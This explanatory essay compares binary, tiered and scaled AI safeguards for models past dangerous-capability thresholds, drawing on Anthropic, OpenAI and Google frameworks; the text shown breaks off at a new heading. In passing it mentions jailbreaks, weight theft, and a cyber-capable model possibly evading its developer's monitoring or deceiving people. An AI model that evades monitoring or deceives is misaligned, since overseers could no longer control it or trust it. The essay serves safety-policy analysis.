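# Whether AI safeguards should depend on how far a model exceeds a danger threshold

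## What a danger threshold is, and what it means to exceed one

In AI governance, a capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a model, without added protection, could contribute to severe harm. AI developers set these thresholds for abilities relevant to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer must give it stronger safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm from a capability, such as filtering the model's answers or protecting the model against theft.

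Models have begun to reach these thresholds. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed its model Astra at the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A threshold alone does not settle whether a model far past it should get more protection than one barely past it.

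A danger threshold can take several forms. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of discovering software vulnerabilities. A developer could set the threshold at a test score, at the number of vulnerabilities a model finds from a given list, or at a human standard such as high-school level. The paper recommends a threshold that is reasonably convenient to measure, corresponds closely to the feared harm, and lets experts agree from the results on whether the model has exceeded it. It also says that people should debate the definition while designing the test, because a dispute at the final assessment does far more damage.

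### If this capability, then these safeguards

A threshold comes with a conditional rule. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) says that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer must delay release or further development if they are not ready. In its worked example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not keep the model.

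The idea dates from early 2023. According to *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025), it began at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, with input from advisers including the researcher Paul Christiano. Painter directs policy at METR. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023, and the company had revised it seven times by May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks. By February 2025, up to 20 companies had agreed to write such a framework by signing the commitments of the AI summit in Seoul.

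The rule appealed to people partly because they could accept it even if they disagreed about the speed of AI progress. Those who thought the dangerous abilities were decades away, or would never come, expected it to require little beyond some testing, while those who thought they were imminent expected it to bring real protection soon. Painter also says that managers tend to see security and safety work as pleasant but marginal to the product, and that such a rule leads them to hire for it because that work could then delay the next model.

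The conditional form was still in use in late 2026, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported.

The "then" half of the rule has to close two routes to a dangerous capability. A malicious user can simply ask the model for help. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but users find "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get around the training. So developers add further layers, and the plans that Anthropic published in October 2024 are typical of them:

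- access controls, which fit the safeguards to the users and can loosen them for partners whom the company has vetted;
- classifiers, separate models that scan requests and answers as they pass and can step in;
- slower monitoring, in which a small, cheap model might flag suspicious exchanges for a larger one to examine;
- a procedure for finding new jailbreaks and patching them quickly.

The other route is to steal the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing and run it without a classifier. Security plans therefore specify which attackers they are meant to stop. A moderate level of security should deter criminal hacking groups, and higher levels are intended to stop states, though experts disagree about how long any company could resist a state.

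Safeguards cost money and reduce a model's usefulness. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Painter mentions the worry that a 30-person AI company might have to halt its research to put strong weight security in place. If safeguards had neither drawback, developers could give every model the strongest set, and how far a model exceeded the threshold would hardly matter.

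### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

To apply the rule, evaluators must find out whether the model has the capability, but they cannot test for it directly. For example, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that evaluators cannot watch an amateur build a bioweapon with a model's help, but they can check whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen.

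Suppose a developer gives its model a multiple-choice test in virology. If the model does badly even though the testers made a serious effort to get its best performance, it probably lacks the textbook knowledge, and is therefore unlikely to be able to coach a beginner through the real work. The developer learns much less if the model does well, because the test doesn't cover the practical parts of the work. A beginner still has to measure out microlitres without contaminating the sample, notice when a step has failed and know what to ask next. This kind of test is called a rule-out evaluation, meaning that it can provide good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability but little evidence that the model has it.

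A rule-in evaluation is harder and more realistic, so a pass is good evidence that the model has the capability, and ideally of how much. *Capability evaluations are not on track*, a call for research proposals from the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, asks for tests on which strong performance would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm. Luca Righetti sketched an extreme example in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024). Non-experts would each get $50,000, a garage-style laboratory and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor, and the other half would have only the internet.

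Developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and a well-powered laboratory study costs millions, according to *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that builds such tests.

Because rule-out tests are the common kind, "crossing the threshold" often means only that a developer can no longer rule out the danger. When Anthropic switched on stronger protections for its model Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it called the step precautionary. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote the company as saying it could no longer clearly rule out the danger. It did not claim to have shown that the danger was there. Many developers also trigger their rules early, at a safety buffer below the actual threshold. A policy can therefore treat a model as over the threshold when it is actually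 a little above it, far above it or still somewhat below it.

### Three meanings of "further over"

Excess is how far a model's dangerous capability lies above a capability threshold. This definition suggests a single scale, and some theoretical work assumes one. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) represents danger as a level *y* and describes testing by a function *r*(*y*), the rate at which testers detect that a system can reach level *y*, not counting tests for greater danger. This simplification is useful because it lets us ask how dangerous a model is and whether testers would detect it, instead of only whether the model is dangerous. In practice, though, a developer who says one model is further over the threshold than another might mean at least three different things.

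The simplest measure of how far a model exceeds a danger threshold is its score on a test. A model that answers 90% of hard virology questions correctly is more capable by this measure than one that answers 60%.

A developer who says a model exceeds a threshold by more might also mean that it gives more uplift to the same people. Uplift is how much a model increases a person's or group's ability to do a harmful task, compared with a stated baseline, usually access to the internet without the model. If one model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous procedure from 1% to 5%, and its successor raises it from 1% to 20%, the successor exceeds the threshold by more in this sense.

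A developer might instead mean uplift to more capable people. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder with some rungs already in place. A state programme already has laboratories, money and trained staff, so a model may supply its last missing rung but leave a novice, who starts with almost nothing, far from the top. Since March 2025, Anthropic's policy has included a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons. Evaluators have so far studied novices more than experts, and in its 2026 *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving listed rule-in tests of whether models help experts among the projects it wanted to fund.

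Two results that CSIS set side by side show how far such measures can diverge. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. To give a sense of the size, if one in ten of the internet group had managed it, 4.7 times the odds would mean about one in three with the model. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which used models of mid-2025, researchers found no significant effect of AI on whether people completed a multi-stage task. On the written measure the help looks large, and on the laboratory measure it may not be there at all. (A trial of that size can miss a modest effect, so the second result does not prove that the help was worthless.)

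How much a model helps experts can also differ from how much it helps beginners. CSIS also describes work from August 2026 in which researchers used genomic language models, which are trained on DNA sequences, to propose thousands of genomes for viruses that kill bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 and found that 16 worked. The project needed expert staff, specially tuned models and extensive laboratory screening, so a tool like that could help a well-equipped laboratory a lot while being almost no help to a beginner.

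Calling a model "far over the line" is incomplete without saying on which measure and for whom. This problem is probably worse in biology than in cybersecurity, where a model can both write an attack and carry it out. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio expects dangerous biological ability to emerge along "a spectrum of uplift", with no single clear line.

### A step, a staircase and a ramp

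If developers had one agreed capability scale, a model's excess would be *c* − *T*, where *c* is its capability on that scale and *T* is the threshold. The possible policies differ in how the strength of the safeguards, *S*, depends on this excess.

With a binary trigger, *S* has one value below *T* and a single higher value everywhere above it. With tiers, there are further thresholds above *T*, each with its own set of safeguards, and *S* stays constant between them. OpenAI's framework has two tiers, High and Critical. With scaled safeguards, *S* starts at a basic level *S*₁ at the threshold and rises continuously with the excess, so *S* = *S*₁ + *g*(*c* − *T*), where *g* is zero at the threshold. In a real policy, *S* would rise with the estimated risk, which depends on more than capability, but the shape would be the same.

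In a hypothetical example, the danger threshold is 100 and there is one higher threshold, at 150. One model is at 102 and another is at 180.

| Response | Model at 102 | Model at 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Classifiers that block weapons requests, monitoring of accounts, weights secured against criminal hackers | Exactly the same |
| Staircase | The same set as on the step | That set, plus identity checks for advanced biology work and weights secured against states |
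| Ramp | The same set, or very slightly more | Wider blocking, closer monitoring, checked users and stronger weight security, each as far as an excess of 80 warrants |

These two models show how the step differs from the other policies, but they barely show how the staircase differs from the ramp. Adding a model at 149 makes that difference clearer. Under the staircase, it gets the same safeguards as the model at 102, and a small improvement to 151 would add the whole second set at once. Under the ramp, the models at 149 and 151 get nearly the same safeguards, and both get considerably more than the model at 102.

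The difference between the two policies can be small. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes that developers keep their existing red lines and add warning levels between them, based on which obstacles to making a weapon a model removes. The more levels a developer adds, the closer it comes to increasing safeguards continuously as a model becomes more dangerous. Some safeguards are also hard to adjust in small steps. A company can gradually raise a classifier's sensitivity or review a larger share of conversations, but it cannot easily make its weights slightly harder for a foreign intelligence service to steal.

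The policies also differ in what a developer has to know. The step requires knowing only whether the model has crossed 100, since a model at 102 gets the same safeguards as one at 180. The staircase requires knowing which side of 150 the model is on. The ramp requires an estimate of how far the model exceeds the threshold, which rule-out tests were not designed to provide and which may take a laboratory study costing millions. The choice between these policies therefore depends largely on whether that estimate is worth getting once a model has crossed the threshold.

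## The case for one line and one response

A binary trigger requires the least measurement, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI uses a purely binary one, since both have defined higher tiers. The case for it therefore comes largely from arguments people have made for parts of it, and some of those arguments support tiers equally well.

### Agreeing before the result is known

By the time a company tests a finished model, it has paid for the training and may already have a launch date. People who want the launch will tend to read an ambiguous result as reassuring. This is harder to do if the company has already set the threshold and what it must do when a model crosses it.

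Gekker and colleagues therefore advise settling the definition of the threshold while designing the test. In their worked example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help software developers with no security training attack their employers' infrastructure. She could define the threshold beforehand as malicious code that spreads through a network from the inside and probably evades standard security software. Experts may still disagree about how bad such an attack would be, but they don't have to resolve that when she makes her decision.

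Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, also see limits set in advance as a check on motivated reasoning, though they are discussing risk thresholds, which specify directly how much risk is too much. For example, a risk threshold might require that the chance of criminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage rise by no more than a given number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on capability, which is an imperfect stand-in for risk but one that evaluators can measure.

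Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, show how hard it is to do without the stand-in. For each route of attack, they calculate expected yearly harm as

E[*H*] = *N* × *P* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* the chance that one succeeds and *h* the harm from a success. They then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. For cybercrime, the baseline they use is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they chose many of the other inputs themselves as illustrations. For biology, they found the evidence too thin to support any number. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) attributes the difficulty to a lack of historical data and the possibility of entirely new kinds of failure. A company that tied its safeguards to estimates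 this uncertain could reopen the argument at every release.

Agreeing on thresholds in advance helps only if their wording makes clear whether a model has crossed them, and often it hasn't. After two and a half years with its policy, Anthropic reported that it found its preset levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Wording also differs between companies. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

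A company can agree on three thresholds in advance as easily as on one. The only advantage of a single threshold in this respect is that it leaves fewer boundaries to dispute.

### "Cannot rule out" as a standard of proof

Tests for a dangerous capability can be inconclusive. If a policy requires new safeguards once a model "has reached" the threshold, an inconclusive result leaves the old ones in place. The same result triggers the new safeguards if the policy requires them whenever the developer "cannot rule out" that the model has reached the threshold. This second standard puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as a drug company has to show that a drug is safe before selling it.

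The standards differ in how probable it must be that a model is over the threshold before the developer acts. Let *p* be this probability, *C* the cost of the safeguards, and *L* the expected loss from releasing a dangerous model without them. If the safeguards work, applying them is worthwhile when *pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*. If *C* is $10 million and *L* is $1 billion, the developer should act on any probability above 1%. A developer that waited until it was 90% sure could accept an expected loss of almost $900 million to save $10 million.

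Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) adopted the "cannot rule out" standard. The company had to test a model fully if it was notably more capable than the last fully tested model, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated. It then had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold, even allowing for foreseeable improvements after training. If it couldn't, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

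Anthropic applied this standard to Claude Opus 4. Astra shows the gap between the two standards. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported only preliminary evidence that the model might meet the Critical threshold, and on 1 September OpenAI concluded that it did.

Precaution has support outside the companies too. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends margins of safety and "good, not perfect" thresholds when data are scarce. Adding unnecessary safeguards is also easier to correct than omitting necessary ones. A developer can withdraw safeguards that prove unnecessary, as Anthropic reserved the right to do if further tests cleared Opus 4, but it cannot recall stolen weights or advice that a model has already given to someone building a weapon.

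One drawback of acting on doubt is that the developer has little evidence to show anyone else. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, it says, its uncertainty made for "a weak external case". Doubt about whether a model is safe justifies a company in protecting that model, but it is much less likely to persuade a competitor to accept the same expense.

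The standard also becomes less informative as models improve. Painter described a set of AI research tasks that METR designed to take experts eight hours. Models already did about as well as the experts did in their first two hours, and he expected it to become harder to use failed tasks as evidence that models lack dangerous abilities. Once dangerous abilities can't be ruled out for any leading model, the trigger can't be used to tell those models apart.

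### Protection instead of measurement

The money and expert time that go into measuring how far a model exceeds the threshold could go into better safeguards instead. A biologist who can design a realistic weapons test could also help find weaknesses in a classifier. Better safeguards can protect the current model and its successors, while a measurement applies only to the model tested.

In 2025, Anthropic introduced a control that limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold a model's weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, which gives the company a chance to notice and block the transfer. The control works the same way whether the model is barely over the threshold or far over it.

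Anthropic has made a similar trade-off for another capability, the automation of AI research. In its February 2026 report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic restated its commitment to write risk reports to the standard of the next threshold for all future frontier models more capable than Opus 4.5, "so as not to rely on difficult and subjective assessments" of capability. It accepted extra work on every such model to avoid arguing over whether each had crossed the threshold. The effort argument for a binary trigger applies the same reasoning to how far a model has exceeded the threshold.

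This argument can go too far, because a developer has to know something about a danger to guard against it. For example, biosecurity experts told Anthropic that most of the danger from its models would come from help with long projects and repeated exchanges. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company therefore concentrated on "universal" jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards reliably, and did not set out to block single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. Knowing how the harm would happen probably shaped this design more than knowing whether the model was 2 or 80 points over the threshold would have.

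### Building for the next model

If a developer finds that its model is only slightly over the threshold, the finding may not be useful for long, because its next model could be much further over. The developer might do better to build now the safeguards that the later model will need.

Both companies have acted partly on this reasoning. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it judged the model well below its biological threshold but thought a successor might not be, so it started preparing stronger protections before it knew whether it would need them. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires additional safeguards during development for models that have reached the Critical level and for those "forecasted to reach" it.

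Recent progress supports the premise, at least for the most capable models. OpenAI said in its April 2025 framework that it had no model at the Critical level, but it had one within seventeen months. Anthropic kept all its models on its basic safeguards until May 2025, and by February 2026 its models were passing most of the biology tests it could run quickly. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but says that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

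Safeguards also take time to build. Anthropic described its stronger set, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), in its first policy in September 2023 and activated it twenty months later. Anthropic was not building it for all of that time, but a developer that started only when its model was far over the threshold would probably be late.

But the pace is partly the developers' choice. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has paused internal training and held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. A developer that can wait for safeguards has less need to build them far in advance.

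Companies also keep releasing smaller models, which may remain only slightly above the threshold long after the largest models have passed it.

The larger difficulty is knowing what to build. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it could not anticipate the right measures for models far beyond the frontier at the time, and it left the details of its higher levels for later. Some measures may not exist yet. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Rapid progress is therefore a good reason to build safeguards for the next model or two, but it doesn't make it possible to build one set that will be enough for every model above the threshold.

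### Near-identical models on either side

The cliff objection is that a binary trigger treats almost equally dangerous models very differently. If the threshold is 100, a model that scores 101 gets the full set of safeguards, while one that scores 99 gets only the basic ones.

One reply is that people accept sharp jumps in consequences elsewhere for the sake of a clear rule. A driver just over the alcohol limit loses a licence that a driver just under it keeps. Adding tiers would still leave jumps, though they would be smaller and more numerous.

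A better reply relies on the "cannot rule out" standard. If a developer must act unless it can show that a model is well below the danger threshold of 100, the working threshold might be 85. Models at 84 and 86 would still be treated differently, but both are below the dangerous level, so the model at 84 is safe and the model at 86 just gets safeguards it doesn't need. This reply works only if the tests are wrong by less than the 15-point margin.

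The cliff may also be rarer in practice than in the example. In May 2025, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and left the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the basic safeguards, but the two models differed in relevant ways. Anthropic found that Opus 4 did substantially better on tasks about acquiring viruses and behaved more worryingly when experts probed it, while Sonnet 4 did not approach the threshold. One pair of models is little evidence, though, and a company with many models of different sizes will eventually have two that fall close together.

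The replies don't resolve a problem of incentives. The more a developer has to spend on safeguards once a model crosses the threshold, the more it gains from a finding just below it, or from moving the threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which discusses Anthropic's 2026 revision, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow. A binary trigger is therefore easier to sustain if developers can afford its single set of safeguards.

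### A model far past the threshold

The opposite complaint is that a model at 180 gets no more protection than one at 102. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks make a model considerably less capable, and argued that an attacker would gain little from them. That may not hold for a model far above the threshold. If such a jailbreak lowered a model's score by 30 points, the model at 102 would fall to 72, well below the threshold, but the model at 180 would fall only to 150 and remain dangerous. The same classifier, with the same weaknesses, would then protect the public much less well from the stronger model.

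A defender of the binary trigger can answer that developers should hold safeguards to one standard and vary the measures used to meet it. ASL-3 requires a model to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Attackers have more reason to persist with a more useful model, so the developer would have to do more to meet the same requirement. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, company frameworks also commonly require an analysis of residual risk, or a safety case, after the developer has added safeguards. A model too dangerous for the standard should fail this second check.

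I think these replies succeed only by giving up much of the policy's simplicity.

To judge the residual risk, a developer has to estimate how dangerous the model is, which the binary trigger was supposed to make unnecessary. A developer can avoid the estimate by stopping development. Under OpenAI's framework, the company must halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. A halt is sufficient however far the model exceeds the threshold, but it is also the most disruptive response available.

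### The burden on legitimate users

If a developer builds its single set of safeguards for the worst case, users of a model barely over the threshold face restrictions that its danger may not justify. Classifiers sometimes block legitimate biology questions, and Anthropic calls such errors inevitable. Gekker and colleagues warn that an overly strict evaluation can needlessly restrict a model's benefits and lead people to distrust the evaluation when a real danger appears.

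Koessler and colleagues note that a capability threshold can be too strict because it leaves out how likely the harm is. Anterola and colleagues account for part of what it leaves out with a multiplier for how a company releases a model. Release through a public interface counts as 1, restricted access counts as less, and publishing the weights can count as more. If a model would add $200 million of expected harm a year through a public interface, and vetting users cut the exposure to a tenth, the expected harm would fall to $20 million. The model's capability would not change, so its position relative to the threshold would not change either.

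Developers can reduce the burden of safeguards by making them strong but narrow. Anthropic's first ASL-3 classifiers covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic expected them to add moderate computing costs and affect a narrow range of legitimate traffic. The company could also exempt vetted organisations from some of the blocking. Protecting the weights hardly affects users, although the developer has to pay for it.

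These measures make it tolerable to apply one fairly strong response even to a model that turns out not to need it. Anthropic judged the cost of ASL-3 to the company reasonable, but warned that the cost might not be reasonable at higher levels, where some safeguards could be impossible without collective action. A single response designed to stop criminals and amateurs is therefore much easier to justify than one that must also stop states.

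## The case for a few levels of safeguards

A developer that can't justify protecting every model against states can prepare two sets of safeguards, one for models that could help amateurs and a stronger one for models that could help more capable attackers. Most leading developers have chosen some version of this, and the EU also asks companies to define tiers of risk in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Tiers are a compromise because the developer responds to how far a model exceeds the first threshold, but only once the model crosses the next one.

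Tiers save money when few models are very dangerous. Suppose the weaker set of safeguards costs $10 million per model and the stronger set $100 million, and a company releases ten models in a year, two of which cross the upper threshold. Giving all ten the stronger set would cost $1 billion, while tiers would cost $280 million. Giving all ten the weaker set would cost only $100 million, but the two most dangerous models would have too little protection.

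Evaluators also have less to prove with tiers than with scaled safeguards. To keep a model in the lower tier, they only have to show that it is below the upper threshold. They can do this with a rule-out evaluation if the model fails it and any model at that threshold should pass.

### Biosafety levels as a model

Anthropic borrowed the idea of levels from biology. American laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels, each of which includes the precautions of the levels below it. Level 1 is for organisms not known to make healthy adults ill, and an ordinary bench with a sink is enough. Level 2 covers moderate hazards such as salmonella. Level 3 is for agents that can spread through the air and kill, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. It requires restricted entry and ventilation that draws air into the room so that none leaks out. Level 4 is for agents such as the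 Marburg virus, which often kills and has no established treatment. Staff work in sealed suits with their own air supply, or handle the agent inside sealed cabinets.

The scheme works in laboratories because biologists usually have a record of how an organism spreads and whether doctors can treat the disease it causes, and they use this to choose a level. A new AI model has no such record, and users may find abilities in it that its developer missed. Even in biology, four levels have proved too few for some work, so many laboratories use an informal "BSL-2 plus", which combines level 2 facilities with some level 3 practices.

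Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on this pattern. ASL-1 was for systems that pose no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the language models of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but added little to what a search engine offers. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic left the definition of ASL-4 for later. As with microbes, the level applied to the whole model.

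But a model can be dangerous in biology and harmless elsewhere. In October 2024, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company began using "ASL" to refer only to sets of safeguards, and tied each set to particular capabilities. Anthropic had also planned to strengthen its safeguards once a model could replicate and adapt on its own, but concluded that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require ASL-3. Instead, it would test a model that reached that level further and prepare stronger safeguards faster.

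In March 2025, Anthropic moved further from the biosafety model by dropping its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Anthropic seems to have meant that a model may cross the threshold for biological weapons long before it crosses the one for automating AI research, so there is no single moment at which an ASL-3 model becomes an ASL-4 model. It does not seem to have meant that danger rises smoothly, a claim that would favour scaled safeguards.

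### From lists of controls to arguments

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect in July. The company now uses ASLs only to describe protections it already maintains. For future models, it found a list of specific controls "overly rigid". The policy instead sets out what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument has to cover.

For example, if a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, its developer should have a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the product or steal the weights. If the model could help create new weapons, the argument must also hold for attackers with plenty of money and staff.

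An argument that a model is safe can reflect how far the model exceeds a threshold better than a checklist can. A company can complete a checklist the same way whether a model is barely or far over the threshold. But the more useful a model is to people who want to cause a catastrophe, the harder it is to argue that they won't cause one with its help. Anthropic makes this explicit for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. While the risk is merely plausible, the argument can be simple and rest mostly on what the model cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to add some combination of monitoring, restrictions on what the model can access, and evidence that it does not tend to deceive people.

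Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an argument of this kind about misalignment, made up of eight claims. One is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that catastrophic harm from unknown and pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If a later model made one of these claims less probable, Anthropic could weaken the claim's wording to show that the risk had grown, even if the model had crossed no threshold.

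The disadvantage is that outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a developer has done enough. Anthropic accepts that one company's idea of good risk mitigation may be very different from another's, and would like third parties to judge the arguments. It also presents the full requirements as recommendations to the industry that it can't commit to following alone. Nathan Calvin criticises this change in a list reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

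### Levels below the danger line

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, graded models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in each area of risk. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower with its safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored High or lower.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* kept only two levels, High and Critical. When a model reaches High, OpenAI must secure it during development and have safeguards in place before releasing it. At Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards against severe harm in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The company defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

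Mowshowitz objected that the two dropped levels, Low and Medium, had shown outsiders when a model was approaching the point at which it needed safeguards. With only two levels left, if High begins at 100, a model at 20 and a model at 95 are both "below High". OpenAI can still publish test scores, but readers then have to work out what those scores imply about danger. However, a level with no consequences gives evaluators another boundary to dispute without making anyone safer. Restoring Low and Medium also would not show how far a model had gone past the danger threshold, because both levels lie below it.

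Google has moved in the opposite direction by adding levels. It built the first version of its framework, from May 2024, around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without added protection might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, introduced Tracked Capability Levels below these, for harm that would be significant but not severe. Google has so far defined one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for misalignment. Unlike OpenAI's old Medium level, the tracked levels have consequences, because Google must assess the remaining risk before it publicly releases a model that reaches one.

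Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, to catch models that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google estimates how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, usually based mainly on stronger safeguards. If the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, Google may reset the alert threshold instead.

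Suppose the critical level is 100 and Google sets the alert at the test score it expects from a model at about 90. If closer study shows that a model with that score is only at 70, the test was too easy and the alert came too early. Resetting the alert then makes sense, though the company deciding whether to reset it also wants to release the model.

This is one of the few places where a major framework explicitly calls for estimating how far a model is from a critical level. But the estimate is for models still below that level, and Google describes no equivalent step for models that have already passed it.

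OpenAI may change its levels again. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that the company's approach to safeguards would have to scale with its models' capabilities, which could mean more levels or a more continuous increase.

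OpenAI does not seem to have published the new version by late 2026. When it placed Astra at the Critical level in September, its announcement still linked to the post that introduced the 2025 framework, and none of the posts on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November is a replacement.

OpenAI has since described its safeguards by stage as well as by level. In an overview published in November, it listed sandboxes (isolated computing environments) for models under research. Models used inside the company get alignment tests and close monitoring, and public release adds protection against misuse at scale. The same model can therefore need different safeguards at different stages. OpenAI has not given up thresholds, though. In its *People must remain in control of the future*, from the end of that month, Altman and Brockman propose proof of adequate safeguards at successive capability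 limits.

### What each level triggers

The table sets out the main levels in the current frameworks of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

| Level | What defines it | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, for example by helping novices make known biological or chemical weapons | Safeguards before release, and security controls during development |
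| OpenAI, Critical | The model opens a new route to severe harm, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen | Safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified what they must be |
| Google, Tracked | The model could help attackers with low to medium resources cause significant but not severe harm, or might seriously undermine human control | An assessment of residual risk |
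| Google, Critical (weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation) | The model could add to expected harm at a severe scale | An assessment of residual risk with a safety case, and security level 2+ |
| Google, Critical (AI research) | The model has substantially accelerated AI progress, or could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities | An assessment of residual risk with a safety case, and security level 3 for acceleration or 4 for full automation |
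| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | The model could replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on detecting such threats |

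When Google assesses residual risk, its staff consider how well the safeguards withstand attack, how widely the company will release the model, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. They can also consider what other companies already offer, because Google's release adds less risk if a rival's public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards. At a critical level, Google adds a safety case, a structured argument that reviewers can examine.

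Google takes its security levels from RAND, which grades security by the attackers it should stop. Google added Level 2+ to deal with insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. It can include background checks, a team that looks for insider threats, and staff who hunt for intruders around the clock. Level 3 may add measures to stop anyone from reaching the model's weights alone. Level 4 may isolate the weights further and harden the data centre. Google says its recommended levels will be effective only if the whole field adopts them.

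The same level can require different safeguards in different areas. At OpenAI, a model that is High for biology needs safeguards against misuse before its release. A model that is High for cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company, because it might be able to evade OpenAI's monitoring. For AI self-improvement, High requires only security controls. OpenAI treats that threshold mainly as a deadline for progress on the safety work it will need at Critical.

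### A different danger at each level

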